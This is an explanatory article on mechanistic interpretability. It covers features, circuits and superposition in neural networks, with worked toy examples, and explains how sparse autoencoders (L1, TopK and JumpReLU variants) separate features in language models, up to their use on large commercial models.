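# Sparse Autoencoders, Features and Circuits: Why Each Needs the Other

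## What are features, circuits and superposition?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings. Engineers choose a network's layout and training procedure, and training sets its weights. A large model has billions of weights, and nobody decides in advance what any one of them will do. Researchers work backwards from the finished weights, roughly as a programmer might reverse-engineer a compiled program without its source code. They want to know which properties of the input the network detects and how it combines them into an output.

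Most of the vocabulary comes from two pieces of work. In 2020 a group at OpenAI analyzed an image classifier and described what they found as features and circuits. In 2022 a group based mainly at Anthropic trained very small networks to show how a layer can hold more features than it has neurons. Most of the research now concerns large language models, nearly all of which are transformers.

### The parts of a transformer

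A transformer language model predicts what comes next in a text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model converts each token into a list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the rest of the computation as layers reading from and adding to a *residual stream*, a running list of numbers at each token position. At any depth, the stream equals the token's original list plus the outputs of all the layers so far. The list may have hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

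The layers alternate between two types. An attention layer moves information between positions: each of its heads reads from the stream at one token and writes to the stream at another, so a pronoun late in a sentence can pick up a name from the beginning. An MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix of weights to get a longer list, typically four times as long, sets the negative entries to zero, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result back to the stream. In symbols,

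MLP(h) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where h is the stream at one position, W₁ and W₂ are the two matrices, b₁ and b₂ are lists of constants that training also sets, and ReLU ("rectified linear unit") is the step that turns negative numbers into zero. Each entry of the longer list is a *neuron*. Many current models use more elaborate attention and MLP layers, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out in their survey of the field, but the division of labour is much the same. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into a score for every possible next token.

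A network's weights stay fixed once training ends, but its *activations*, the numbers it computes on a particular input, change with every prompt. We can think of a list of activations as a point in a space with one dimension per entry. A *direction* in that space is a mix of entries in fixed proportions. The simplest direction uses only one entry and corresponds to a single neuron.

There is some reason to study neurons individually, because ReLU acts on each one separately. No such operation acts on the individual coordinates of the residual stream. If we rotated all of its coordinates and rotated the surrounding weights to match, the model would behave identically. We therefore have no reason to expect entry 417 of the residual stream to mean anything by itself, and to interpret the stream we have to look for meaningful directions.

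### Features and circuits

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, made three claims about neural networks, which they themselves called speculative:

1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, and they correspond to directions.
2. Weights connect features to form circuits.
3. Analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks. They called this universality.

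"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" defines a feature as a single number that the network computes from its input, and a meaningful feature as one that responds to a property a person can put into words, such as a floppy ear. A circuit is a subgraph of the network, with features as its nodes and weights as its edges. If the nodes are neurons, an edge is the weight between them. If they are directions, multiplying the weight matrix by both directions gives the edge, which measures how much activity along the earlier direction affects activity along the later one.

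Researchers have not fully settled on a definition of a feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three. "Any function of the input" is too broad, since *cat plus car* would count. "Any property humans understand" is too narrow, since a model of protein folding might use a chemical structure that no chemist has described. They leaned towards the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, but admitted that this is slightly circular. In practice, most methods treat a feature as a direction in activation space that represents one property the model uses. Barez and colleagues allow for more complicated shapes, and add the requirement that raising or suppressing a feature must change the associated behaviour.

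The standard example of a feature comes from InceptionV1, the image classifier that Olah and colleagues studied. One of its early layers contains neurons that respond to curved lines with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each neuron responds most strongly to one orientation, and together they cover the full circle. When the researchers gradually rotated an image that made one of these neurons fire, that neuron stopped firing and the neuron for the next orientation started. According to *Curve Detectors*, a follow-up article, these neurons fire at only 10% of the positions in an image.

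The curve detectors form a circuit because each one gets most of its input from simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image, so a 5×5 grid of weights links an early curve detector to a later one. If both respond most strongly to the same orientation, the positive weights in that grid trace out the curve itself, with small negative or zero weights around them. Each short piece of curve in the right place and direction therefore raises the later neuron's activation. Early detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path and lower it. The next layer uses the curve detectors to build detectors for more complex shapes and three-dimensional geometry. Olah and colleagues note a long tail of smaller connections that this account leaves out.

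"Zoom In" offers much less evidence for universality than for its other two claims, and acknowledges this. Curve detectors also appeared in three other image classifiers, AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, but curve detectors are simple features from early layers, and the comparison was informal. The other two claims do not depend on universality. If it failed, researchers could still study circuits, but they would have to start again with each model.

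### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Curve detectors are an easy case because the features line up with neurons, but often features don't. Another InceptionV1 neuron responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. When Olah and colleagues generated images to excite the neuron as strongly as possible, they got whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, which suggests that the neuron responds to several distinct things rather than to some subtle quality that cats and cars share. They called neurons like this *polysemantic*. Language models also have them. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small transformer that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Polysemantic neurons are a serious obstacle to reading circuits because a weight between two of them connects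 every meaning of one to every meaning of the other.

InceptionV1 also provided a clue about why some neurons respond to unrelated things. One of its middle layers has a neuron that detects cars by looking for windows towards the top of its field of view and wheels towards the bottom. The weights into the next layer spread this car feature across several neurons that mostly detect dogs, rather than passing it to another car neuron. The network therefore mixes cars with dogs after it has already detected cars separately. Olah and colleagues proposed that this frees neurons for other uses, and that later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear in the same place.

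The term *superposition* now refers to a network storing more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons.

### Three features in two neurons

Two neurons give a two-dimensional space, which has room for only two directions at right angles, so a third feature has to overlap with the others. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), includes a small example that shows how a network can work despite this overlap.

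We give three features, A, B and C, directions of length 1 in the plane of the two neurons, with 120 degrees between each pair. A is (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.87) and C is (−0.5, −0.87). To store a set of features, we multiply each direction by its feature's strength and add the results. To read a feature back, we take the dot product of the neurons' activity with that feature's direction (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add), then apply ReLU. The dot product of any direction with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −0.5.

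| Active at strength 1 | Activity of the two neurons | Readings for A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only A is present, the overlap produces false readings of −0.5 for B and C. ReLU sets these negative readings to zero, so the answer is exactly right. When A and B are both present, each lowers the other's reading from 1 to 0.5. When all three are present, their directions cancel and the neurons have the same values as when none is present, so no decoder could tell the two cases apart.

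The two neurons look polysemantic, since neither stands for a single feature. The second, for example, is positive for B and negative for C (the toy model allows negative activity before the readout). The three features are still present, but only as directions.

How well this scheme works depends on how often features coincide. Suppose each is present independently with probability p. At p = 0.5, more than half of the inputs that contain any feature contain at least two, and the scheme garbles them. That share falls to about 5% at p = 0.05 and about 1% at p = 0.01. Features that are absent from most inputs are called *sparse*, and sparsity makes superposition worthwhile. Shi and colleagues calculate the error in an even smaller case, where two features share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions. Sharing gives an expected squared error of 2p², compared with p for storing one feature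 perfectly and dropping the other, so sharing is better whenever p is below one half. The ReLU also matters, because without it the best linear readout recovers only half of each feature's variance, however sparse the features are.

These arrangements are made by hand, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that training also produces them without help. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of artificial features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it, with a ReLU at the output. One network had two dimensions for five features of unequal importance. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90% absence, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Networks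 without the ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions.

Real layers have thousands of dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. If features lie along these directions, each pair interferes only slightly, so a network can have several features active at once.

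None of this proves that large language models use superposition. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear how much of their toy results would carry over, and four years later Barez and colleagues still classify superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Finding polysemantic neurons isn't enough to prove it, because they have other possible causes. For example, in a model with two neurons, two features at right angles to each other don't overlap, but each will activate both neurons if its direction lies at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Bricken and colleagues describe a model with one neuron that is either on or off, and four mutually exclusive features that each predict a different next token. The prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours a polysemantic neuron even though the model has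 no superposition.

Work on InceptionV1 itself more directly supports the idea that examining single neurons can miss features. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders, small networks that separate mixed activations into candidate features, to the same early layers. The autoencoders found additional curve detectors that filled gaps in the known family, and they split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner parts. Superposition would predict these results, though Barez and colleagues caution that such methods can find interpretable features even without superposition.

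### Intervening on a network

A feature may closely track a property of the input without the network using that feature. To test whether the network uses it, researchers change activations while the network runs and see how this affects the output.

*Ablation* sets a unit's activation to zero, or to its average over a dataset, to see how the model's behavior changes. *Patching* replaces it with the same unit's activation on a different input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes saving activations from "The Louvre is in", inserting some of them while the model processes "The Colosseum is in", and checking whether its answer moves from Rome towards Paris. Ablating a unit disturbs everything it carries, including the fact that the sentence is in English, whereas patching between these two prompts isolates whatever depends on the landmark. *Steering*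 raises, lowers or replaces a feature's activation, often by adding or subtracting a multiple of its direction, to push the output a particular way.

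## Why must features be separated before circuits can be read?

Anyone with a copy of a model can read all of its weights, but a weight only means something to a reader who knows what the units at both ends represent. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares this to reading a computer program. We can't interpret the line y = x + 5 until we know, say, that x is someone's age in 2020 and y is their age in 2025.

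Someone who reverse-engineers a compiled program has to make up names for its variables. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) does something similar for InceptionV1, labelling each neuron with an image generated to excite it. Once two neurons are labelled, a reader can see from the grid of weights between them, for instance, how the position of a wheel affects a car detector. Olah adds that variables ultimately get their meaning from the operations that use them, so the dependence runs both ways. But a reader still needs names for the units to start interpreting the weights.

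### One weight, 25 connections

Labels stop working when neurons are polysemantic. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the weight between them amounts to 25 connections that nobody can consider individually. Suppose the weight is 0.8 and the network relies on only one of the pairings, from cat faces to pets, while the other 24 are side effects that weights elsewhere cancel out. All 25 share the same 0.8, so the weight alone doesn't show which one matters. A path through three such neurons has 125 possible readings.

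According to "Zoom In", researchers can still list the cases in which a polysemantic neuron fires and reason about its circuits to some extent, but the reasoning gets harder with every connection they add.

Bricken and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by considering a whole layer. The volume of an activation space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions, a problem known as the *curse of dimensionality*. The small transformer they studied has 512 neurons in its MLP layer. Even if each neuron could only be on or off, the layer would have 2⁵¹² possible states, or about 10¹⁵⁴, and nobody could examine more than a tiny fraction of them. They see no way to understand such a space unless it splits into independent parts that each make sense alone. The dictionary they examined most closely has 4,096 learned features. If each feature means the same thing whatever else is active, 4,096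 descriptions cover all the combinations.

Neurons also split activation space into parts, but a polysemantic neuron doesn't have a meaning of its own. Whether its activity indicates a cat or a car depends on how active the other neurons are.

Real inputs occupy only a small part of the input space. Olah once favoured studying that part and ignoring the rest, but came to think that it is still far too large. Any object could enter a photograph from any side, and each possibility adds another dimension. Researchers can avoid the problem by studying toy networks with very few inputs, or a network's behaviour near a single input, but they then learn little about anything else.

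Even after its features are separated, a large model may have too many to understand one by one, as Olah (2023) acknowledges in *Interpretability Dreams*. Olah hopes that they fall into families, as the curve detectors do. Still, a very long list of features is a much easier problem than one that grows exponentially.

### Cats, cars and four weights

A small example shows how separating features can simplify a set of connections. Take two upstream neurons that represent cats and cars, and two downstream neurons that represent pets and vehicles. (To keep the arithmetic simple, we leave out the ReLU.) Each feature uses both neurons in its layer:

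cat = pet = (1, 1)/√2

car = vehicle = (1, −1)/√2

Dividing by √2 gives each direction a length of 1. The weights between the two layers are

W = [[1.5, 0.5], [0.5, 1.5]]

where each inner pair of numbers holds the weights into one downstream neuron. All four weights are positive, so a diagram of the neurons would show each upstream neuron exciting both downstream neurons. Nothing in that diagram suggests that the network treats cats and cars separately.

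Now we send each feature through the weights:

W · cat = (1.5 + 0.5, 0.5 + 1.5)/√2 = (2, 2)/√2 = 2 × pet

W · car = (1.5 − 0.5, 0.5 − 1.5)/√2 = (1, −1)/√2 = 1 × vehicle

We find the connections between features by taking the dot product of each result with each downstream direction. The connection from cat to vehicle is (2 × 1 + 2 × (−1))/2 = 0, because the contributions of the two downstream neurons cancel.

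| | From cat | From car |
|---|---|---|
| To pet | 2 | 0 |
| To vehicle | 0 | 1 |

Four connections have become two, and both make sense. We haven't changed the network at all, only the directions in which we describe it.

This example is easier than real cases in two ways. First, we already knew which directions stood for cats and cars, which is why we believe the table. A clean table of connections is not evidence that the directions mean anything, because a standard technique called singular value decomposition can find perpendicular directions that make *any* matrix look this tidy, including a matrix of random numbers.

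Second, the features here are at right angles, which they can't all be in superposition. If three features are again spaced 120 degrees apart in two neurons, and the next layer receives the neurons' activity unchanged and uses the same three directions, then each feature has a connection of 1 to itself and −0.5 to each of the other two. Those negative connections come from crowding three features into two neurons, and they remain even when we know the three directions exactly.

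### Changing a mixed unit

Mixed units cause the same trouble when we try to alter a network. Suppose we want to stop the network in the example from treating cats as pets, without changing how it treats cars. We could set the first upstream neuron to zero or remove the cat direction from the upstream activity.

| Change to the upstream layer | Pet and vehicle readings for a cat | Pet and vehicle readings for a car |
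|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| First neuron set to zero | 1, −0.5 | −1, 0.5 |
| Cat direction removed | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

Setting the neuron to zero only halves the response to cats. It also halves the response to cars and introduces two false readings. Removing the cat direction instead eliminates the response to cats without changing the response to cars or introducing false readings.

Permanent changes to the weights work the same way. Setting the upper-left weight to zero lowers all four feature connections by 0.75, including the two that should stay at zero. To cut the connection from cat to pet without changing the others, we have to change W to [[0.5, −0.5], [−0.5, 0.5]]. This edit removes only one connection between features, but it changes every weight between neurons and sets none of them to zero, so someone looking only at neurons would be unlikely to think of it.

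Olah and colleagues propose weight edits as a test of understanding. Researchers who understand a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will do. When the units are mixed, the prediction has to cover every behaviour those units serve, including behaviours nobody has noticed yet.

### What a useful decomposition has to do

Any method can divide a layer's activity into pieces and call them features. According to Bricken and colleagues, the result helps us interpret the network if it meets three conditions:

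1. We can interpret when each feature is active. The description should hold on a diverse dataset, which may include artificial examples designed to test it.
2. We can interpret what each feature does to later layers, and this is consistent with when it is active.
3. The features explain a significant portion of what the layer does, as measured by the model's prediction loss.

It is easy to meet some of these conditions and fail others. The original neurons fully satisfy the third, since together they are the whole layer, but the polysemantic ones fail the first. The directions from a singular value decomposition also preserve all the information in the layer, but they may have no clear meaning. A dozen clean features might satisfy the first two conditions but leave nearly all of the layer unexplained.

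A decomposition that met all three would let researchers calculate how much a feature contributes to the layer's output, and to the next layer's activations, on a given example. They need those contributions to build a circuit. They could also monitor the network for a specific feature, change its behaviour predictably by changing feature values, and design inputs that activate a chosen feature and elicit certain outputs. Finally, they could show that the network has learned some property of the data and uses it on a specific example. The next section explains how sparse autoencoders try to find such a decomposition.

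### Circuits that researchers found without separating features

People have read circuits without first separating their features, even though the argument so far, taken at face value, implies that this is impossible. In language models, they did it mostly with attention heads.

Transformers with no MLP layers are the easier case to explain. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage et al.) points out that once we fix where each head attends, everything else in such a model is linear, so we can multiply its matrices together. In a one-layer model, this gives us two tables for each head. One shows how strongly each token attends to each possible earlier token, and the other shows how attending to a token changes the score of every possible next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, but we can interpret any entry because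 it connects one token to another and we already know what tokens are.

In a two-layer model, the same approach revealed *induction heads*, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. They do this even on repeated strings of random tokens.

These results fit the claim that a connection needs meaningful ends. Elhage and colleagues used the model's inputs and outputs as the ends, so they didn't have to interpret anything in between. This method fails once the model has an MLP layer, because the matrices can't be multiplied through its ReLU. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and many attention heads interact with them, so Elhage and colleagues estimate that their method covers less than the remaining third.

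Even without MLP layers, an attention head can be too coarse a unit. If a single head in the one-layer model raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". This happens because the head stores which word to attend to separately from which word to predict next, so it can't specify all three words together.

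*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is a harder case for the argument because it studies a complete language model, GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". To find out how, the researchers worked backwards from the model's output, patching one path at a time by replacing what a head sent along it with what that head produced on a similar sentence with three unrelated names. If this reduced the model's preference for the right name, the path mattered.

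They ended up with 26 heads in seven groups. The main steps are simple:

1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has already appeared.
2. Other heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers attention away from "John".
3. A third group attends to the remaining name and copies it to the output.

When the researchers ablated all the other heads, the circuit preserved 87% of the gap between the model's scores for the two names. Their account of the circuit also led them to try confusing the model by repeating Mary's name as well. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" made the model prefer the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%, although Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

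Heads can also be good units for editing. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, reproduced the circuit in the larger GPT-2 Medium and also tested the model on questions about the colour of an object in a list. Adjusting four heads to act more as they do in the names task raised the model's accuracy on the colour questions from 49.6% to 93.7%.

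### How many jobs does a head have?

The usual reply is that whole heads look simple only because researchers study them on one task at a time. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) accept that work on heads has identified interesting roles, but say that large components play many unrelated roles across the full range of text. For example, *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) describes a head that helps continue ordered sequences, such as "Monday" to "Tuesday", and also helps complete acronyms.

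Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, estimated how many attention heads do more than one thing. They trained sparse autoencoders on the attention layers of GPT-2 small and inspected the ten learned features most closely associated with each of its 144 heads. All ten features were closely related for only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of the heads do at least two different things. This figure is rough because it relies on human judgement of a small sample of features, and the authors acknowledge that they may have missed some single-purpose heads.

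They did check one head without using an autoencoder, by ablating every head in its layer in turn. The same head had the largest effect both on copying digits from earlier in a text and on completing web addresses, so removing it to stop one behaviour would damage the other. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) notes that ablating such a head can show that it is important but not what it does.

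A head used in two tasks may be doing the same thing in both, though, so we shouldn't count every task as a separate role. Merullo and colleagues found that 25 of the 32 most important heads in the colour circuit (78%) also belonged to the names circuit. They think the circuits overlap because both tasks require selecting one of several options in the text and copying it.

Most heads may have several roles, yet Wang and colleagues could read a circuit made of them, probably because their prompts separated the roles. All the prompts came from 15 sentence templates, so a head with five roles might use only one throughout the experiment. If that is true of the heads at both ends of a connection, the connection has one possible reading instead of 25. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) similarly classifies heads using inputs from the task under study, on the grounds that their roles depend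 on the inputs.

The drawback is that the labels may not hold elsewhere. In the names circuit, for example, induction heads help to indicate *where* the repeated name first appeared, which is not the job they were named for.

### A strong claim and a weak one

The names circuit shows that we can find a circuit without first separating features, at least for a narrow task. Separating them may still be necessary, or nearly so, for a whole model on all of its inputs, because then we can't choose prompts that hold every other meaning constant. Olah considers splitting activations into understandable parts essential to the success of the field, although he also writes that uninterpretable neurons make a network much harder, but not impossible, to reverse-engineer.

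The weak claim is that separated features make circuits finer and more readable. Ameisen and colleagues are closer to this position. They build circuits from learned features but say that their method can also produce useful insights with ordinary MLP neurons. Later work has directly tested using neurons instead.

Some of the best evidence for the weak claim comes from the names circuit. Wang and colleagues had established that some heads pass along a "position signal" about the first "John", and that this signal matters more than the identity of the name, but they could not work out what it consisted of. Kissane and colleagues split the output of one of the attention layers involved into learned features and ablated them one at a time. Three had a notable effect, and all three fired on repeated names according to whether the earlier mention came before or after the word "and". The signal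 may therefore represent which side of "and" the name was on, rather than its position in the sentence.

They tested this by patching, without an autoencoder. In one experiment, they replaced the two relevant layers' outputs at the repeated name with those from prompts that had different names and extra text in two places, but had the repeated name on the same side of "and". This preserved 93% of the model's preference for the right name, compared with setting those outputs to zero. In another, the only change was replacing "and" with "alongside", and only 43% of the preference was preserved. A researcher could have run both experiments in 2022 using only attention heads, but would first have had to guess that "and" was the word to change.

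## How does a sparse autoencoder separate features?

The learned features that pointed Kissane and colleagues to the word "and" came from a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that researchers train on activations recorded from one part of a model as it processes ordinary text. Training the SAE doesn't change the model's own weights. Researchers don't specify which features the SAE should find. It learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions, and researchers then check whether those directions mean anything.

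### Encoder, decoder and loss

Suppose x is the list of activations at one token, such as the values of 512 neurons. The SAE that Bricken and colleagues used processes it in two steps:

f = ReLU(E(x − d) + e)

x̂ = Df + d

The first line is the *encoder*. It subtracts d, a list of constants that stands for a typical activation, multiplies by the matrix E, adds another list of constants e, and applies ReLU. Each entry of f is the activation of one learned feature.

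The second line is the *decoder*. Each column of the matrix D is a direction in activation space, and together the columns make up the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's activation, sums the results and adds d back. This gives x̂, the reconstruction of x.

Training adjusts both matrices and both lists of constants to reduce the average of

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

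The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is an L1 sparsity penalty, which adds up the activations of all m learned features. Researchers choose λ, and a higher value leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse.

The SAE could halve the penalty without making the activations any sparser, by halving every activation and doubling the length of every direction. The reconstruction would stay the same. Bricken and colleagues prevent this by keeping every direction at length 1.

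The encoder and decoder have separate weights because detecting a feature differs from rebuilding it. Bricken and colleagues found that when two learned features had similar decoder directions, their encoder weights pointed further apart, which helps stop one feature from firing in place of the other.

### Why the dictionary is larger than the layer

If a layer stores three features in two neurons, a dictionary with only two directions must drop a feature or merge two. SAEs therefore have more units than the layer has neurons. Nobody knows how many features a model uses, so researchers usually train dictionaries of several sizes.

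With 512 neurons and 4,096 learned features, we have 512 equations and 4,096 unknowns, so infinitely many sets of feature activations could produce the same x. An SAE could even rebuild x perfectly by copying each neuron, which would teach us nothing. Sparsity makes the problem solvable because, if only a few of the 4,096 features can be active, usually only one small set of directions fits. The mathematical field of compressed sensing studies when this works.

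We can see the penalty's effect in the earlier example, where A is (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.87) and C is (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose the two neurons have the values (2, 0).

| Activations of A, B, C | Reconstruction | Sum of activations |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 2 |
| 3, 1, 1 | (2, 0) | 5 |

Both codes rebuild the input exactly, because the three directions add up to zero and raising all three activations by the same amount doesn't change the result. But the penalty is lower for the first code, which is also the simplest explanation, that only A is present. An encoder can easily produce this code if its weights are the three directions. It computes 2, −1 and −1, and ReLU turns these into 2, 0 and 0.

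The penalty also affects which directions the SAE learns. If we turn the whole dictionary by 60 degrees, its directions become (0.5, 0.87), (0.5, −0.87) and (−1, 0). The SAE can still rebuild (2, 0) exactly, but only by using the first two directions at strength 2 each, for a total of 4 instead of 2. As long as A, B and C mostly occur alone, the original directions give a smaller penalty. If A and B always occurred together at equal strength, a single direction for the pair would give a smaller penalty than separate directions, which is one reason a learned feature may not match a feature the model uses.

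Combinations also expose a limit of the encoder. When A and B are both present, it reads each at only half its strength, as in the earlier table. No other choice of weights and constants fixes this without getting some other input wrong. Slower algorithms that search for the best code for each input would get both strengths right. Bricken and colleagues tried several such methods, but chose the SAE because it can train on billions of activations. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features that the model itself cannot read. An SAE's encoder is built much like an MLP layer, so it should be similarly powerful.

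### Shrinkage, and two ways to avoid it

The L1 penalty has a side effect: it charges for how strong a feature is, as well as for whether it is active. Suppose only A is present, at strength 2, and λ is 0.4. The SAE then minimises

(2 − f)² + 0.4f

The minimum is at f = 1.8, where the loss is 0.76, compared with 0.80 at the correct value of 2. The SAE has found the right feature but underestimates its activation. This is called *shrinkage*, and with this λ it lowers every activation by 0.2.

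Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) looked for shrinkage in trained SAEs in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They kept the same features active on each input but recalculated their strengths to give the best reconstruction. In SAEs with an L1 penalty, the recalculated activations tended to be higher than the originals.

A penalty on the *number* of active features, known as an L0 penalty, would avoid shrinkage. It would add 0.4 to the loss however strongly A is active, so the best value would be exactly 2. But a count changes in jumps, and ordinary training needs a loss that changes smoothly.

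Gao and colleagues avoided the problem by removing the penalty. Their *TopK* SAE keeps the k largest values that the encoder computes and sets the rest to zero, so researchers choose the number of active features directly. In their tests on GPT-2 small, the TopK SAE rebuilt activations better than the ReLU version at the same sparsity. Its drawback is that it uses k features for every token, however simple or complicated the token is.

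TopK can also leave ties. If k is 3 in our example, then (2, 0, 0) and (3, 1, 1) are equally good. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found a version of this in real models, where separate training runs rebuilt the same dominant direction from different sets of features. Adding a small L1 penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2 raised the share of the 50 most important features that reappeared in another run from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%.

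The other common solution is *JumpReLU*, which *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) introduced for SAEs. It gives each feature a threshold, sets values below it to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. Suppose the encoder computes 2.0 when a feature is present but 0.3 when it is absent, because of interference from other features. A threshold between the two values sets the 0.3 to zero and leaves the 2.0 unchanged.

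| Rule | Feature present | Feature absent |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| ReLU after subtracting 0.3 | 1.7 | 0 |
| JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 | 2.0 | 0 |

An ordinary ReLU has to accept either the false positive or a reading that is too low. JumpReLU avoids both.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues train the JumpReLU thresholds with an L0 penalty. A tiny change to a threshold almost never affects the loss on a single input, but the average loss over many inputs changes smoothly. They estimate that change from inputs where a feature's value is very close to its threshold, so that switching the feature off lowers the penalty by λ but may make the reconstruction worse. On Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK SAEs at the same sparsity. Both types produced a few features that fire on more than 10% of tokens, and these tended to be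 harder to interpret.

### Dead features

Some learned features stop firing during training. When a ReLU's output is zero, it passes back no signal about how to change the weights behind it, so a feature that is inactive on every input, called a *dead* feature, can't recover by itself. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of an SAE's features could die without preventive measures.

Bricken and colleagues restarted dead features by *resampling* them at four points during training:

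1. They found every feature that had not fired in the previous 12,500 training steps.
2. They measured the SAE's loss on about 819,000 activations and picked one for each dead feature, favouring those with the highest loss.
3. They pointed the feature's decoder direction at the activation they had picked.
4. They gave its encoder the same direction, but with small weights, so that the feature would fire only weakly at first and not disturb the others.

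Dead features can thus become active again on the inputs that the SAE reconstructs worst. Gao and colleagues instead initialized each feature with matching encoder and decoder directions, and added a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct what the live features fail to reconstruct. This left only 7% of the features dead in their largest SAE.

### The first detailed demonstration

Bricken and colleagues first tried to avoid polysemantic neurons by training models in which very few neurons fire at once. The neurons remained polysemantic, so they took apart an already trained model instead. They chose a one-layer transformer because its features affect the output almost linearly, which makes the features easier to check. They collected 8 billion activations from its MLP layer and trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, including the 4,096-feature one mentioned earlier.

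One feature in that dictionary responds to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens are in Arabic script, but they make up 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires, and 98% of those on which it fires strongly. No neuron is as specific to Arabic script, and the one whose activity best matches the feature's responds to a mixture of non-English languages. An SAE trained on a second transformer, which differed only in its random starting weights, found a very similar feature (the correlation between their activations was 0.91).

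The feature also affects what the model predicts. Ablating it made Arabic characters less likely in Arabic text. When the researchers fixed it at its highest observed value as the model continued a list of numbers, the output changed to Arabic script. These effects are good evidence for the feature because the SAE was trained only on the layer's activations, with no information about how the rest of the model used them. Bricken and colleagues describe similar features for DNA sequences, Hebrew and base64, a way of writing computer data as text.

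They had picked these examples because they were easy to test, so one of them also scored a random sample of learned features and neurons without knowing which was which. The maximum score was 14, and the scoring considered weak activations as well as strong ones. The median score was 12 for the learned features and 0 for the neurons, so the scorer usually couldn't even guess what a neuron represented.

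The evidence that the dictionary captures most of the layer is weaker. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the layer's benefit to its predictions. Their largest dictionary kept 94.5%. They consider such figures overestimates, since a new transformer with a small MLP layer can reach similar percentages.

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues developed the same method in parallel and published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* in 2023. In a six-layer model, they again found that learned features were much easier to interpret than neurons.

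### From one layer to public dictionaries

It was not clear whether SAEs would work on large models. Bricken and colleagues warned that training an SAE might cost more than training the model itself.

Two groups showed in 2024 that it was feasible to train SAEs on large commercial models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. The SAEs were trained only on activations from text, but a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge also fired on pictures of it. Dead features were a serious problem, rising from 2% of the smallest dictionary to 65% of the largest. A few weeks later, Gao and colleagues reported a TopK SAE with 16 million features, trained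 on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens.

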